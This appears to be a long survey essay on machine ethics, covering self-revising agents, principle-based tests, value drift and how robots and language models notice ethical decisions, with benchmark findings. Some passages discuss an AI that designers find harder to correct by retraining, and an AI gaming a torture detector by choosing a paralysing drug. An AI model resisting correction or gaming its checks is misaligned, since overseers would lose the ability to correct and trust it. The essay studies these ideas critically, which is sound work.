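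Feelings can also correct principles. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is stealing from Jim's owner and ought to turn Jim in, but he can't bring himself to do it. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, who urged the SS to overcome any pity they felt for their victims. A machine that always let its principles override its sympathy would be safe only if its principles were already good. It seems better for an agent to treat its feelings as evidence, even when it ends up deciding against them.

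### An agent that revises its own values

Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, would have the machine do this weighing itself. He objects that a machine which perfectly obeys a rule such as "do not harm any human" still relies on its designer's understanding of good and bad. His proposal, *Free agents* (December 2023), describes a machine that could develop its own:

1. **A map of the world.** The agent explores and learns which actions lead from one situation to another.
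2. **An initial evaluation.** The designer gives each situation a number, and the agent tends to move towards higher numbers. In animals, evolution did this job.
3. **Mental actions.** The agent has a private workspace where it can store, compare and change information. It learns to use the workspace by trial and error, much as it learns to move.
4. **Reasoning.** By combining mental actions, it works out things it hasn't observed and makes better plans.
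5. **Revision.** From time to time, it uses the same reasoning to change the numbers. The result depends on its old evaluation, what it now knows and how it has learned to reason.

A belief about what matters doesn't by itself change what an agent does, so Campolo sketches a chain of automatic steps that could connect the two. Suppose the care robot starts with a rule to go to whoever cries loudest, but later comes to believe that all residents matter equally. A monitor in the robot detects the conflict and stores the better response of also checking on the quiet resident. The next time both residents need help, the robot uses the stored response, and the monitor then overwrites the old rule.

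The belief in equality still needs a source. Campolo thinks people begin to reason morally when they notice that they could steer their lives in different directions and ask which is worth taking. He hopes an artificial agent would do the same if it could observe its own behaviour, needed to reason to succeed, and read some ethics. He says empathy and the capacity for pleasure and pain might also be necessary.

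Campolo's test for such an agent is whether one built in the year 1500 would have told people that witch hunts were a terrible idea. An agent that copied the values around it would probably have joined in. But an agent that can reject its neighbours' bad values can also reject good ones, and Campolo accepts that its designers would find it harder to correct by further training. He thinks this is worth it because criminals and dictators would also find it harder to retrain.

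For language models, he suggests a simpler version. Someone tells a model how its developers trained it, asks what training objective would have made it more ethical, trains a new model with that objective, and repeats the process. Today's models could give a sensible answer, but each model judges improvement by the values it already has. If the first one slightly overrates obedience, its successor may overrate it more, and nothing in the loop would reveal the error. Campolo illustrates a similar problem in people with Alfred, who thinks he is immune to bias even though he grew up in a cult that shaped his reasoning as well as his beliefs.

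### Whether sociopaths would reason their way to kindness

Byrnes objects that Campolo pays too little attention to the initial evaluation. He points out that any two people have a lot in common that an AI need not share with them. He strongly doubts that a society made up entirely of intelligent sociopaths would progress towards equality and respect for the individual. He also recalls accounts of people trying to teach sociopaths to care about others, in which the sociopaths came to understand ordinary people's values better but used the knowledge to manipulate people.

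A 1992 study by Marnie Rice and colleagues followed men who had been through an intensive group therapy programme at a secure hospital in Ontario. Among psychopaths, 77% of the treated men later committed violent offences, compared with 55% of similar men who went to prison instead. Among the other offenders, the treated men did better. However, the programme was unusual in that it included LSD and nude group sessions, and later reviews don't support the idea that therapy generally makes psychopaths worse.

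Campolo answered that he expects agents with different starting points to converge to some extent, but doesn't know how much or under what conditions. He wants to find out by experiment, and says the more convergence he sees, the less the initial evaluation will interest him. In the meantime, he thinks language models' imperfect ability to judge whether a sentence describes something wrong would be a useful starting point.

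Campolo also thinks history has moved towards liberal values far too steadily for the trend to be a random walk. Byrnes is unsure. He says somebody in a world where oppression had steadily increased could still write an article celebrating moral progress, describing the change as growing loyalty to family or country. Campolo replied that many ethicists in that world would probably disagree, whereas hardly any in ours deny moral progress on the grounds that patriotism has declined. But ethicists in our world grew up in societies that had already become more liberal, so their agreement is weak evidence.

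Byrnes seems right about the sociopaths. They might well agree to ban murder, since a ban would make each of them safer, but like the punching robot, they would have no motive to spare anyone who couldn't hit back. In 2025 Campolo went further and argued that any conscious agent would act morally if it had enough knowledge. Sociopaths are conscious, so he would have to say that they don't know enough. His claim is hard to test, because he could say the same of any conscious agent that behaved badly.

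His best argument is about designing a robot whose artificial brain works much like a human one, with pleasure, pain and empathy, and giving it an ordinary school education. Nobody would expect this robot to care only about cuddling elephants. The argument is convincing, but the designer gave the robot empathy from the beginning, so the example supports Byrnes's view of the initial evaluation as much as Campolo's view of reasoning.

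### Testing actions against principles

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, want moral principles that don't depend on what anyone happens to feel or do. They argue that a machine that learns ethics from people will also learn to favour its own group, judge in its own interest and overlook wrongdoing. Training it only on the judgements of professional ethicists wouldn't help much, since studies have found that irrelevant factors sway ethicists as easily as they sway other people. A norm also isn't valid just because it evolved.

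They use three principles from moral philosophy. An agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. The agent must choose the action that does the most good overall among those the other principles allow. It must also respect other people's autonomy. They then derive a *test proposition* from each principle. This is a statement that must be true for the action to be ethical, and the machine checks by observation whether it is true.

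Their first example is a man who steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. In their notation, his plan passes the first test only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here *a* is the thief, C stands for his reasons and A for the theft. The formula is true if he can rationally believe (◇ₐ) it is physically possible (P) for everyone with these reasons to steal, while his own reasons still apply and he steals too. He can't, because shops would install better security and he would no longer get away with it. A machine could check this by asking shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip similarly fails the test, because other drivers would start to ignore sirens.

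The autonomy test is more useful for the care robot. Kim and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who wants to catch a bus and plans to cross the road if no cars are coming. A bystander who pulls her out of the way of a car she hasn't seen doesn't violate her autonomy, because she never planned to walk in front of one. The patient who refuses her noon pill because it makes her feel sick plans not to take it. Hiding it in her yoghurt would conflict with that plan, so the robot must not do it.

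If she refuses the pill only because she wrongly thinks she has already taken it, the test is harder to apply. She planned to skip the pill if she had taken one, and she hasn't, so hiding it in her food might seem as innocent as pulling the pedestrian back. But she presumably also plans to eat food only if she knows what is in it. Whether the robot violates her autonomy therefore depends on which plans its programmers attribute to her, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on how one formulates a plan.

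The principles can correct some of the faults of emotion, because whether a plan passes doesn't depend on how much distress anyone shows. But Kim and colleagues don't try to prove the principles, and Berker's reply to Greene suggests that people will judge them partly by whether the results seem right. Most of us would reject a principle that permitted torture, for example.

### Explaining values through evolution

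Another proposal is to define human values scientifically, using evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by how it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Human values would then be the moral intuitions that nearly everyone shares because of common genes. These intuitions clearly rank some outcomes; for example, almost nobody wants an AI to kill all humans. But they don't settle how to rank many other outcomes, so people have to argue about those.

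This approach is attractive because it also predicts where intuitions will go wrong. People crave sugar because it was once scarce, and now the craving makes them ill. Sympathy may have a similar flaw if it evolved in small groups and works badly among eight billion people. An AI that understood this could give intuitions less weight in situations they didn't evolve for. The proposal also counts people's willingness to reflect and change their minds as an evolved human value, which leaves room for revision.

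Critics replied that copying human values into an AI wouldn't make it safe, because people want to survive and many want power and status, and an AI with the same desires could be very dangerous. The critics also regard concern for all humanity as recent and unusual, so an AI that took its values from evolution might well favour its own tribe. The proposal's defender answered that, now that nuclear weapons exist, people should think of their tribe as the whole species and its pets. The critics pointed out that many technologically advanced groups are killing one another.

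Both sides agree that an AI should not simply copy human motives. The defender wants it to learn what people value and work for their welfare, without acquiring a survival instinct. One critic observed that training is more like breeding dogs than natural selection, so developers can select for helpfulness. This is sensible, but a developer who keeps sympathy and removes ambition is choosing between motives by some standard other than evolution.

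The defender also argues that sympathy for an AI we have built is a mistake, because moral feelings evolved for dealing with other living things, and that giving rights to a very powerful AI could get everyone killed. A critic replies that if an AI could suffer, its suffering would matter regardless of what our feelings evolved for, and that people could care about it without giving it power. We can use evolutionary psychology to recognize when a feeling has strayed outside its original purpose, but wider sympathy is sometimes an improvement, as the change in attitudes to interracial marriage shows.

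### Whether moral values should come first

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin thinks developers shouldn't treat moral values as a separate subject for an AI to master before the others. Sharadin (2024) examines three assumptions that might justify this approach in *Morality first?*.

Sharadin disputes the claim that morality matters most, arguing that a slight moral discourtesy doesn't always outweigh an enormous benefit to oneself. He adds that a machine with no regard for truth could be at least as dangerous as one with no regard for morality. If an AI were equally accurate about both and a developer could slightly improve its accuracy about only one, he would toss a coin to choose between them.

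The second assumption is that methods for teaching moral values will work for other values. Sharadin doubts this because different values depend on different features of the world. A written description may be enough to show that an act was unfair, but perhaps nobody can fully appreciate chocolate without tasting it.

The third is that values interact mainly by outweighing one another, so an AI could learn each kind separately and compare them later. But values also change one another. A cruel joke, for example, may be funnier when its target is a dreadful person than when it is someone everyone loves. If values generally work like this, an AI that had studied only morality would misunderstand even morality. Sharadin says many philosophers take this view seriously, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He suggests that AIs should learn all kinds of value together, or at least those that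 interact most.

Language models learn about jokes and manners alongside cruelty during pretraining. Human emotions also don't come sorted into moral and non-moral ones. Suppose a patient refuses a pill partly from disgust at it and partly from pride in managing alone. A robot that considered only the moral part of her reaction would struggle to understand why she refused.

Sharadin's coin toss argument is less persuasive, because improvements of equal size needn't be equally valuable. A developer could reasonably start by fixing the mistakes that would do the most irreversible harm. Many of those will be moral mistakes, even if moral considerations don't always outweigh other considerations.

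Sharadin is more convincing when he argues that developers can't be neutral. An AI may identify a joke as funny, hurtful and politically useful, but it still needs a way to weigh these values to decide whether to tell it. Either the developer decides how to balance them or users do, and Sharadin wants developers to be open about which. The care home also makes a decision about values if it lets each resident choose how far the robot should put her comfort ahead of her health.

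### An aversion to torture

Any agent that can revise its values might discard the ones that keep it safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two dilemmas he has struggled with, one about an AI's gut reactions and one about its values. An aversion to torture illustrates both.

Suppose designers train a detector on thousands of scenes that people have labelled, and use it to give a powerful AI a bad feeling about torture. In most of the scenes labelled as torture, somebody is holding the victim down and the victim is crying out. The detector learns to subtract 5 points for each. The designers can then freeze it, or keep updating it as people label new scenes:

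| New scene | Frozen detector | Updated detector |
|---|---|---|
| Guards hold a prisoner down and beat him until he screams | −10 | −10 |
| A rescuer holds a screaming climber down to set her broken leg | −10 | 0 |
| An interrogator injects a prisoner with a drug that causes agony but paralyses him | 0 | 0 |

Updating corrects the mistake about the climber, because people can see that the rescuer is helping her, but not the mistake about the drug, because people see a man lying quietly and label the scene harmless. An AI trying to get the prisoner's secrets would therefore have a reason to choose the drug. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

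The moral judgment of the people who supply the labels can also get worse. In 2002 a US Justice Department memo argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. An AI that took its labels from officials who accepted the memo would have learned to tolerate inflicting much severe pain that fell below that threshold, while a frozen detector would have kept its earlier standard.

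But freezing a detector fails when people's understanding improves. In 1829 a prison opened in Philadelphia that kept inmates alone in their cells, which reformers considered kinder than whipping. A detector frozen that year would still treat solitary confinement as a humane alternative. Charles Dickens, who visited the prison in 1842, thought solitary confinement was worse than any torture of the body, and United Nations rules adopted in 2015 prohibit it for more than 15 days in a row.

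Byrnes calls the same choice about emotion labels the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*. His *value drift dilemma* arises even if the detector works perfectly, because the AI might change its mind about whether torture is wrong. Unless the designers lock in the judgement that it is, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and in its own understanding. But locking it in prevents moral growth and makes the AI brittle when the world changes. In 1500, courts in much of Europe used torture to get confessions, and designers who locked in the values of that time would have preserved the practice.

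One compromise is to let the AI extend its aversion to new cases but never drop an old one. It could then learn to object to solitary confinement, and it would keep objecting to beatings even if someone wrote a memo justifying them. However, it would also keep treating the rescuer as a torturer. And if it had been built in 1500, its designers would have had no aversion to judicial torture for it to extend.

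Byrnes finds both sides of each dilemma unacceptable. He says he keeps rejecting one approach because of one side, switching to another, and rejecting that because of the other side, until he starts to suspect that no solution exists. He considers this a mistake, because human societies face the same dilemmas and would even if nobody could build advanced AI. If he has to choose, he leans towards letting the AI keep changing and trusting it to protect what it cares about, as he does on pride.

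This trust depends heavily on where the AI starts, because an AI that only mildly disliked torture might not bother to stop a series of small exceptions. Byrnes also hopes to postpone some of the upheaval by having an early AI discuss the problem with people before anyone builds the most disruptive technologies. He admits that hard thinking could change the AI's picture of the world even without new technology. The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued that losing faith in God is a fairly mild change of this kind, because the world still contains people, and that a picture made only of particles is much stranger. An AI that stopped thinking in terms of people might have nothing left to which its aversion to torture could apply.

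van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, doubt that designers can ever fully align an autonomous robot with human values, partly because those values change. They also warn that a robot with a morality of its own might not share ours. They would therefore plan for mistakes, as the builder of a playground does who can't stop children from falling but can keep the climbing frame low and the ground soft. For the care robot, this could mean arms too weak to hold anyone down and no access to the drug cabinet without a nurse, whatever it came to believe about torture.

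## How an agent could notice that a decision is an ethical one

A care robot could have excellent values and still fail to apply them to a routine task like giving medication. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's autonomy test would stop it from hiding a pill in its patient's yoghurt, but the robot will only run the test if it notices that hiding the pill raises an ethical question. If it considers only how to get the patient to swallow the pill by one o'clock, hiding it in yoghurt is an efficient solution.

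Most designs for ethical machines leave out the step of noticing that a decision is an ethical one. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, points out that these designs assume the machine already knows the morally relevant facts, such as whether an enemy soldier is surrendering. A real robot has to work these out from images, sounds and what people tell it. If it gets them wrong, it will give the wrong answer even if its ethical reasoning is perfect.

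Briggs illustrates this with a very simple ethical rule. A robot in a room full of soda-can towers must not knock down any tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody else, so when the operator tells the robot to knock it down, the robot refuses. The operator then steers the robot in front of the red tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives into the tower, because its program doesn't include the fact that this would knock the tower down. The programmer can add that fact, but the robot would also have to account for cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. A robot that can also throw things will need many more facts.

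Noticing that a decision is an ethical one is a moral version of the *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that philosophers use the term for the puzzle of how a machine can tell which of its beliefs to reconsider when it acts. Briggs cites a story by Daniel Dennett about three robots. The first rescues its spare battery by pulling out the wagon that holds it, without working out that the bomb on the wagon will come too. The second tries to work out every consequence, and the bomb explodes soon after it proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third is busy listing all the consequences it has decided to ignore. A care robot that checked every action for every way it might hurt somebody would be stuck like the second robot. It needs a quick way to tell that a decision deserves ethical thought before it has done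 the thinking.

People can also lie to the agent. Briggs's operator claims that the robot's sensor is broken and the red tower is actually green. A robot that believes everything will knock the tower down. One that trusts its own sensors will reject this lie, but may still believe the operator's next one, that the owner has given him the tower. A robot that stops listening after any unethical order is harder to fool, but useless to someone who has just forgotten which tower is whose. In a care home, a son who is tired of arguing might falsely tell the robot that his mother has agreed to take her pill in yoghurt.

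Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that designers can't list the ethical situations in advance, because any ordinary situation can become one. He imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up with a cat on top of it. The cat jumps off in fright and sprains its ankle. In his second example, a warehouse robot stops suddenly to avoid a worker who was about to dash past, and the worker runs into it. Both robots have safety measures, but neither would know that it had hurt anyone, so neither could learn from the accident.

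### What people notice

The psychologist James Rest treated noticing as a separate skill. In the 1980s he divided moral behaviour into four parts: seeing that a situation involves morality, judging what would be right, wanting to do it more than the alternatives, and carrying it through. He called the first part moral sensitivity, which includes working out how each possible action would affect the people involved.

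Rest, Muriel Bebeau and colleagues played dental students recorded conversations between dentists and patients and asked the students to respond as the dentist. Nobody in the recordings pointed out the ethical problems. The students' scores on this test were only modestly related to their scores on a standard test of moral judgement, which suggests that someone can be good at resolving dilemmas but poor at spotting them.

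Situations also differ in how easy they are to recognise. In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that people are more likely to notice a moral issue if it has high *moral intensity*, which has six components:

- **Magnitude of consequences:** how much harm or good the act does in total.
- **Social consensus:** how widely people agree that it is wrong.
- **Probability of effect:** how likely it is that the act will happen and cause the harm.
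- **Temporal immediacy:** how soon the harm will come.
- **Proximity:** how close the person deciding feels to the victims.
- **Concentration of effect:** how few people bear the harm. Refusing ten warranty claims of $10,000 is more concentrated than refusing 10,000 claims of $10.

Hiding the pill has low intensity by most of these measures. The patient may never find out, any harm is small, and her family may approve. Jones was describing people, so a designer shouldn't copy the whole list. Magnitude and probability are good reasons for a machine to examine a decision more closely. Social consensus is a worse one, because a machine that relied on it would miss wrongs that most people accept, as with witch trials in 1500.

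In 2000, Kenneth Butterfield, Linda Treviño and Gary Weaver tested some of these ideas on 291 people whose job was to gather information about rival companies. Participants were more likely to notice an ethical issue in a scenario when the consequences were serious, when the description used moral language, and when they thought their colleagues would see a problem.

People following a routine can fail to notice that a decision is an ethical one, even when lives are at stake. Dennis Gioia coordinated vehicle recalls at Ford in the early 1970s, when reports came in of Pintos catching fire after low-speed collisions, and he voted against a recall. In 1992 he wrote that he hadn't seen this as an ethical decision, because he was following a routine for picking out faults that were frequent and had a clear cause. After twenty years he may remember his own part too favorably, but his account is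 believable.

Being in a hurry seems to have a similar effect. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were slightly pressed for time and 10% of those who were late. Preparing a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students hadn't realized the man might need their help. Others arrived looking anxious, so they had probably noticed him and decided not to keep the experimenter waiting.

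### Fixed triggers

The simplest way to make a robot notice an ethical decision is for its designers to give it a list of conditions, such as "the patient has refused" or "this involves medication". The robot begins ethical reasoning whenever one of them is true. This method is fast and predictable, and an inspector can read the list.

A list of ethical issues fails when a problem comes from something nobody thought to include. In one of Scheutz's examples, a patient who can hardly move wakes up in terrible pain and asks her care robot for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would be harmless, but it is required to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine, and the wireless connection is down. It must either break the rule or let her suffer needlessly. The broken connection turns a routine request into a dilemma, yet no designer would list it as an ethical issue.

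Adding rules after each failure doesn't help as much as one might expect. Scheutz starts with a robot that always takes a particular action in a particular situation, where that action happens to be wrong, and follows the repairs:

1. The designers forbid the action. The robot now does nothing, which may also be wrong.
2. They forbid doing nothing. The robot takes the best action that is still allowed.
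3. In some situations every option breaks a rule, so the robot has nothing left to choose.
4. They let it take whichever action it rates highest in those cases. But its ratings include costs such as energy, so it might call for help and wait beside a badly injured man because carrying him to hospital would drain its battery.

All four versions take for granted that the robot can recognise the situation in the first place, a problem Scheutz deliberately sets aside.

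*What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) concludes more generally that no set of exceptionless principles can capture all of morality, and that people can master morality without one. If that is right, no list of triggers will be complete. A designer could add a very broad condition, such as "this could affect somebody's welfare", but nearly everything the robot does in a care home would meet it.

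Fixed triggers still seem right for a few serious matters that designers can foresee. A robot about to give medicine without recorded consent should always stop, whatever it has learned or feels.

### Emotion as an alarm

An agent that has many needs but can pursue only one goal at a time must be able to drop what it is doing when something more urgent comes up. In 1967 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, suggested that emotion serves this purpose. He thought a noticing process runs alongside the main task and interrupts it in response to sudden events, bodily needs or disturbing memories. The agent can also learn which events are worth interrupting for.

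For the care robot, a moral alarm of this kind might work as follows:

1. The robot is laying the table. Meanwhile, a simple process keeps estimating how each resident feels.
2. A resident cries out, and the robot's Sympathy Reward drops sharply.
3. The drop passes a threshold, and the robot stops laying the table.
4. It works out what has happened and whether it should do something about it.

The alarm doesn't depend on a list of causes, and the robot would stop whether the resident had trapped her hand or received bad news. Language models may already have something similar, since Claude Mythos Preview deliberated more before destructive actions when Anthropic's researchers steered it towards frustration or paranoia.

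But an alarm based on distress misses any wrong that upsets nobody, such as the pill in the yoghurt. It also responds poorly to large numbers of distant victims. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. The alarm can also miss gradual change. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman found that people playing auditors approved exaggerated estimates more readily when the exaggeration had grown gradually than when it appeared all at once.

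*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, ties the alarm to values instead of distress. Each of the agent's values has a number for its importance, another for how widely society shares it, and a list of conditions that violate it. When the agent believes one of these conditions holds, the value is "at stake", and the agent adopts the goal of restoring it. It then makes plans for both its moral and its personal goals, predicts how much pride, shame, joy or distress each plan would bring, and weighs these feelings to choose a plan. In their example, Max wants a chocolate and can only get one by stealing Mary's. If honesty matters more to him than chocolate, he gives up the idea.

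In this design, emotion helps the agent choose, but the agent still relies on a fixed list to notice that a decision is an ethical one. Suppose the care robot's list of autonomy violations includes force but not concealment. The robot would expect to feel ashamed of holding the patient down, but not of hiding her pill.

Briggs describes earlier work in which the roboticist Ronald Arkin used emotion differently. Arkin's robot has a level of simulated guilt that rises whenever it learns that it has acted unethically, and the more guilt it has, the more cautiously it behaves. Briggs sees this as a less demanding substitute for a full investigation, since the guilt signals that something went wrong without identifying what. That could be useful for a robot with an incomplete list. However, the guilt rises only after the harm, and only if somebody tells the robot that it did wrong or it works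 this out for itself.

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, planned to go further and let moral emotions choose between ethical theories. Their robot would consult at least three: utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, and W. D. Ross's list of duties, any of which can give way to a weightier one. When the theories disagree, the robot's emotional state and the context decide which one prevails. The robot calculates its empathy as

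empathy = a(β − θ),

where β is the power of the situation to evoke empathy, θ is the robot's threshold, and *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the situation calls for an empathic response. One of their test cases is an older person who is learning to sort her pills and getting frustrated. With β = 8, θ = 3 and a = 0.6, the robot would have 3 units of empathy. That might be enough to tip it from Kant's ban on lying to a utilitarian white lie about how well she is doing, though, as the plan acknowledges, deceiving her could make the sorting less safe.

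The plan doesn't explain how the robot would recognize an ethical decision, because the robot calculates its empathy only after establishing that the situation calls for some. A robot that chooses its moral theory based on its feelings may also be merely finding reasons for its first reaction, as Haidt thinks people do. Arkin and his co-authors intended to compare the robot's choices with those of ethicists and ordinary people, which would at least show how often this leads it to choose wrongly.

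### A learned detector

A third option is to train a program on many examples of decisions that people have labelled by whether they raise an ethical question. The program scores each new decision, and the robot pauses for ethical reasoning when the score is high enough. Nobody has to write down what makes a decision an ethical one, so the program can learn patterns that its designers couldn't state.

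Language models seem to learn some of these patterns without labels. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes features inside Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that respond to particular moral subjects. One responds to graphic accounts of extreme suffering, such as a description of maggots eating a rabbit alive. Another responds to large-scale atrocities, but also to the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*. A robot that used this feature to detect ethical decisions might stop to reflect when a resident only asked for a copy of the play.

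False alarms matter because most decisions aren't ethical ones. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 raise an ethical issue. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 9 real cases and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

Flagged decisions can still be worth following up. If thinking about a decision loses a robot 5 points but prevents a loss of 200 whenever the issue is real, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real issue is above 5/200, or 2.5%. That chance is well above 2.5% for a flagged decision but only 1% for an average one, so a robot that stopped to think about everything would lose more than it gained.

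Real detectors make more mistakes than this one. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, measured how well several models recognised moral content of any kind in Reddit comments. The best was DeBERTa, a small language model they had trained for the task. At one setting, it missed 22% of the moral comments and wrongly flagged 22.5% of the others. The table shows what would happen if the care robot's detector had the same error rates. The net benefit is relative to a robot that never stops to think.

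| How the robot decides when to think | Real cases caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Chance that a flag is real | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinks | 10 | 990 | 1.0% | −3,000 |
| Detector in the example | 9 | 50 | 15.4% | 1,508 |
| DeBERTa, specially trained | 7.8 | 223 | 3.4% | 405 |
| o4-mini | 5.9 | 193 | 3.0% | 181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.2 | 365 | 2.2% | −224 |

Claude Sonnet 4 catches more real cases than the other two models, but if a missed case loses the robot 200 points, the model raises so many false alarms that the robot would do better never to think at all. If a missed case lost it 2,000 points, thinking would be worthwhile even at a 0.25% chance of a real case, and the robot should think about every decision it had time for.

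The Reddit figures are only a rough guide to how well a model would recognise an ethical decision, because they measure how well models recognise moral comments. Newer models may also do better. Skórski and Landowska counted a comment as moral if even one annotator did, so a model could agree with the majority of annotators and still appear to miss cases.

In the original example, the detector misses one ethical decision in ten. The robot won't find these by checking the decisions it didn't flag, because only about one in 940 of those is an ethical one. The misses will also be systematic. If the people who labelled the examples overlooked hidden medication, the detector will miss it every time, and the harm will keep falling on the same quiet patients.

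A regular review of past decisions might catch some of these cases. Campolo's free agent already reconsiders its values periodically or when certain conditions are met. Campolo doesn't specify the conditions, so his proposal doesn't settle when an agent should start thinking about ethics.

### The case against full moral sensitivity

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (*Ethics and Information Technology*), Graff (2024) argues that machines are unlikely ever to notice everything a good person notices. He asks only whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, including in situations new to it, and doesn't require it to have consciousness or free will.

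Graff takes his account of moral sensitivity from philosophers influenced by Aristotle. They think of it as a practical skill, closer to playing jazz than to knowing a set of facts. They compare it to perception, because a good person often sees that a friend needs help without working it out. They also think no set of rules could fully describe it, because some of what matters morally is unique to one relationship. Martha Nussbaum gives the example of the history two friends share.

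This means a machine can't rely on rules alone. Suppose a patient has refused treatment and a healthcare robot must decide whether to tell his family. The right choice depends on many things, including whether he can make his own decisions and how overbearing his relatives are. A designer could write a rule that the robot should tell relatives who are "appropriately concerned". But people show concern in many ways, such as their tone of voice and how often they visit, so the robot would need further rules to recognise it, and those would be just as incomplete.

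Graff has a different objection, which is that machines that learn from examples may learn the wrong pattern, like the network in Yudkowsky's story about the tanks. Children face the same problem, but they grow up sharing what Wittgenstein called a "form of life", the common background of needs, reactions and practices that makes some ways of continuing a pattern feel natural. Machines lack this background. Graff adds that combining rules with learning would produce a machine with the weaknesses of both. He concludes that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in limited areas of public morality, where this kind of sensitivity matters less.

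The argument against rules is convincing, and the trouble Briggs had with a single rule about soda cans supports it. The argument against learning is less conclusive. Language models don't share human life, but they have learned from an enormous written record of it, including people's accounts of their friendships and overbearing relatives. Researchers can test whether that is enough. Even if Graff is right, people also miss a great deal, so a machine could fall short of full sensitivity and still notice more than a hurried nurse. But Graff's limited areas don't help the care robot much, because personal relationships matter in almost everything it does.

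### Testing language models

Most moral tests for language models make the ethical issue obvious. A typical test story leaves out irrelevant details, uses words such as "steal", and ends by asking what someone should do. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with ordinary people on 12 stories of this kind, and then on 12 new ones that hid the important facts among irrelevant details and avoided moral language. In each experiment, nearly 600 non-expert judges compared pairs of answers.

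On the standard stories, four of the six models were better than people at identifying the morally relevant features, and none was worse. On the new stories, none was better and three were worse. The scores imply that judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a person's about 58% of the time on the standard stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only about 41% of the time on the new ones. These differences are modest, and the people had some help because the researchers used only the best human answer to each story. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which suggests either that expertise doesn't help with noticing or that the judges couldn't recognise it.

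These models are now old, and a larger test of newer ones has produced better results. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 short stories and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each. They then repeated the stories with an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation as a distraction. If a model can tell what matters in a story, its list should mean much the same with or without the distraction.

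The similarity between the two lists averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, on a measure where 1 means identical meaning. For lists about unrelated stories, it was only 0.57 to 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much smaller and weaker model sometimes scored no higher than the level for unrelated stories, so the measure can detect failure.

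Stability doesn't prove that the lists were right. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gave the same vague list for every story would be perfectly stable. Stable lists also don't guarantee stable verdicts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant context could shift models' moral judgements, which might happen if a model identified the same facts but weighed them differently. It is also difficult to tell whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the facsimile problem. For a care robot, this distinction may matter less than whether the patterns remain reliable in new situations.

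A bigger limitation is that the researchers asked the models to look for moral features. A care robot making lunch would have to notice them without being asked. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without mentioning ethics. The models worked as travel agents that could search for activities and buy tickets. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a night tour of the royal palace. Across 13 such scenarios, an agent that picked at random would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time.

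No model did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided exploitation in 64.7% of bookings, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided it in only 19%. The pattern held when the researchers changed the prices, ratings and order of the options, and they found no sign that the models behaved differently because they suspected a test.

The researchers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request best, so a model that simply gave customers what they asked for would score far below chance. A model might also have noticed the bull and decided the choice was the customer's, which is a defensible view about a legal activity. The bookings alone can't show whether the models failed to notice the animals or noticed them and gave them little weight.

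Some evidence suggests that the models failed partly because they did not notice the ethical issue. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time. They tended to do better on activities whose treatment of animals attracts more public discussion (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). Jones would have expected this of people, who notice an issue more readily when there is a consensus that it is wrong. The link is uncertain with so few scenarios, but it is what one would expect if the models learned to detect ethical issues from what people write about.

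Brazilek and colleagues then told the models that they worked for an ethical travel company that favoured experiences good for people, animals and places. The instruction didn't mention bullfights or any other activity. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. So the models could tell which activities were harmful, but mostly didn't use this knowledge until something prompted them to. Moral language had a similar effect on Butterfield's participants. But the instruction also allowed the models to put animals ahead of the customer's request, so some of the improvement may reflect obedience.

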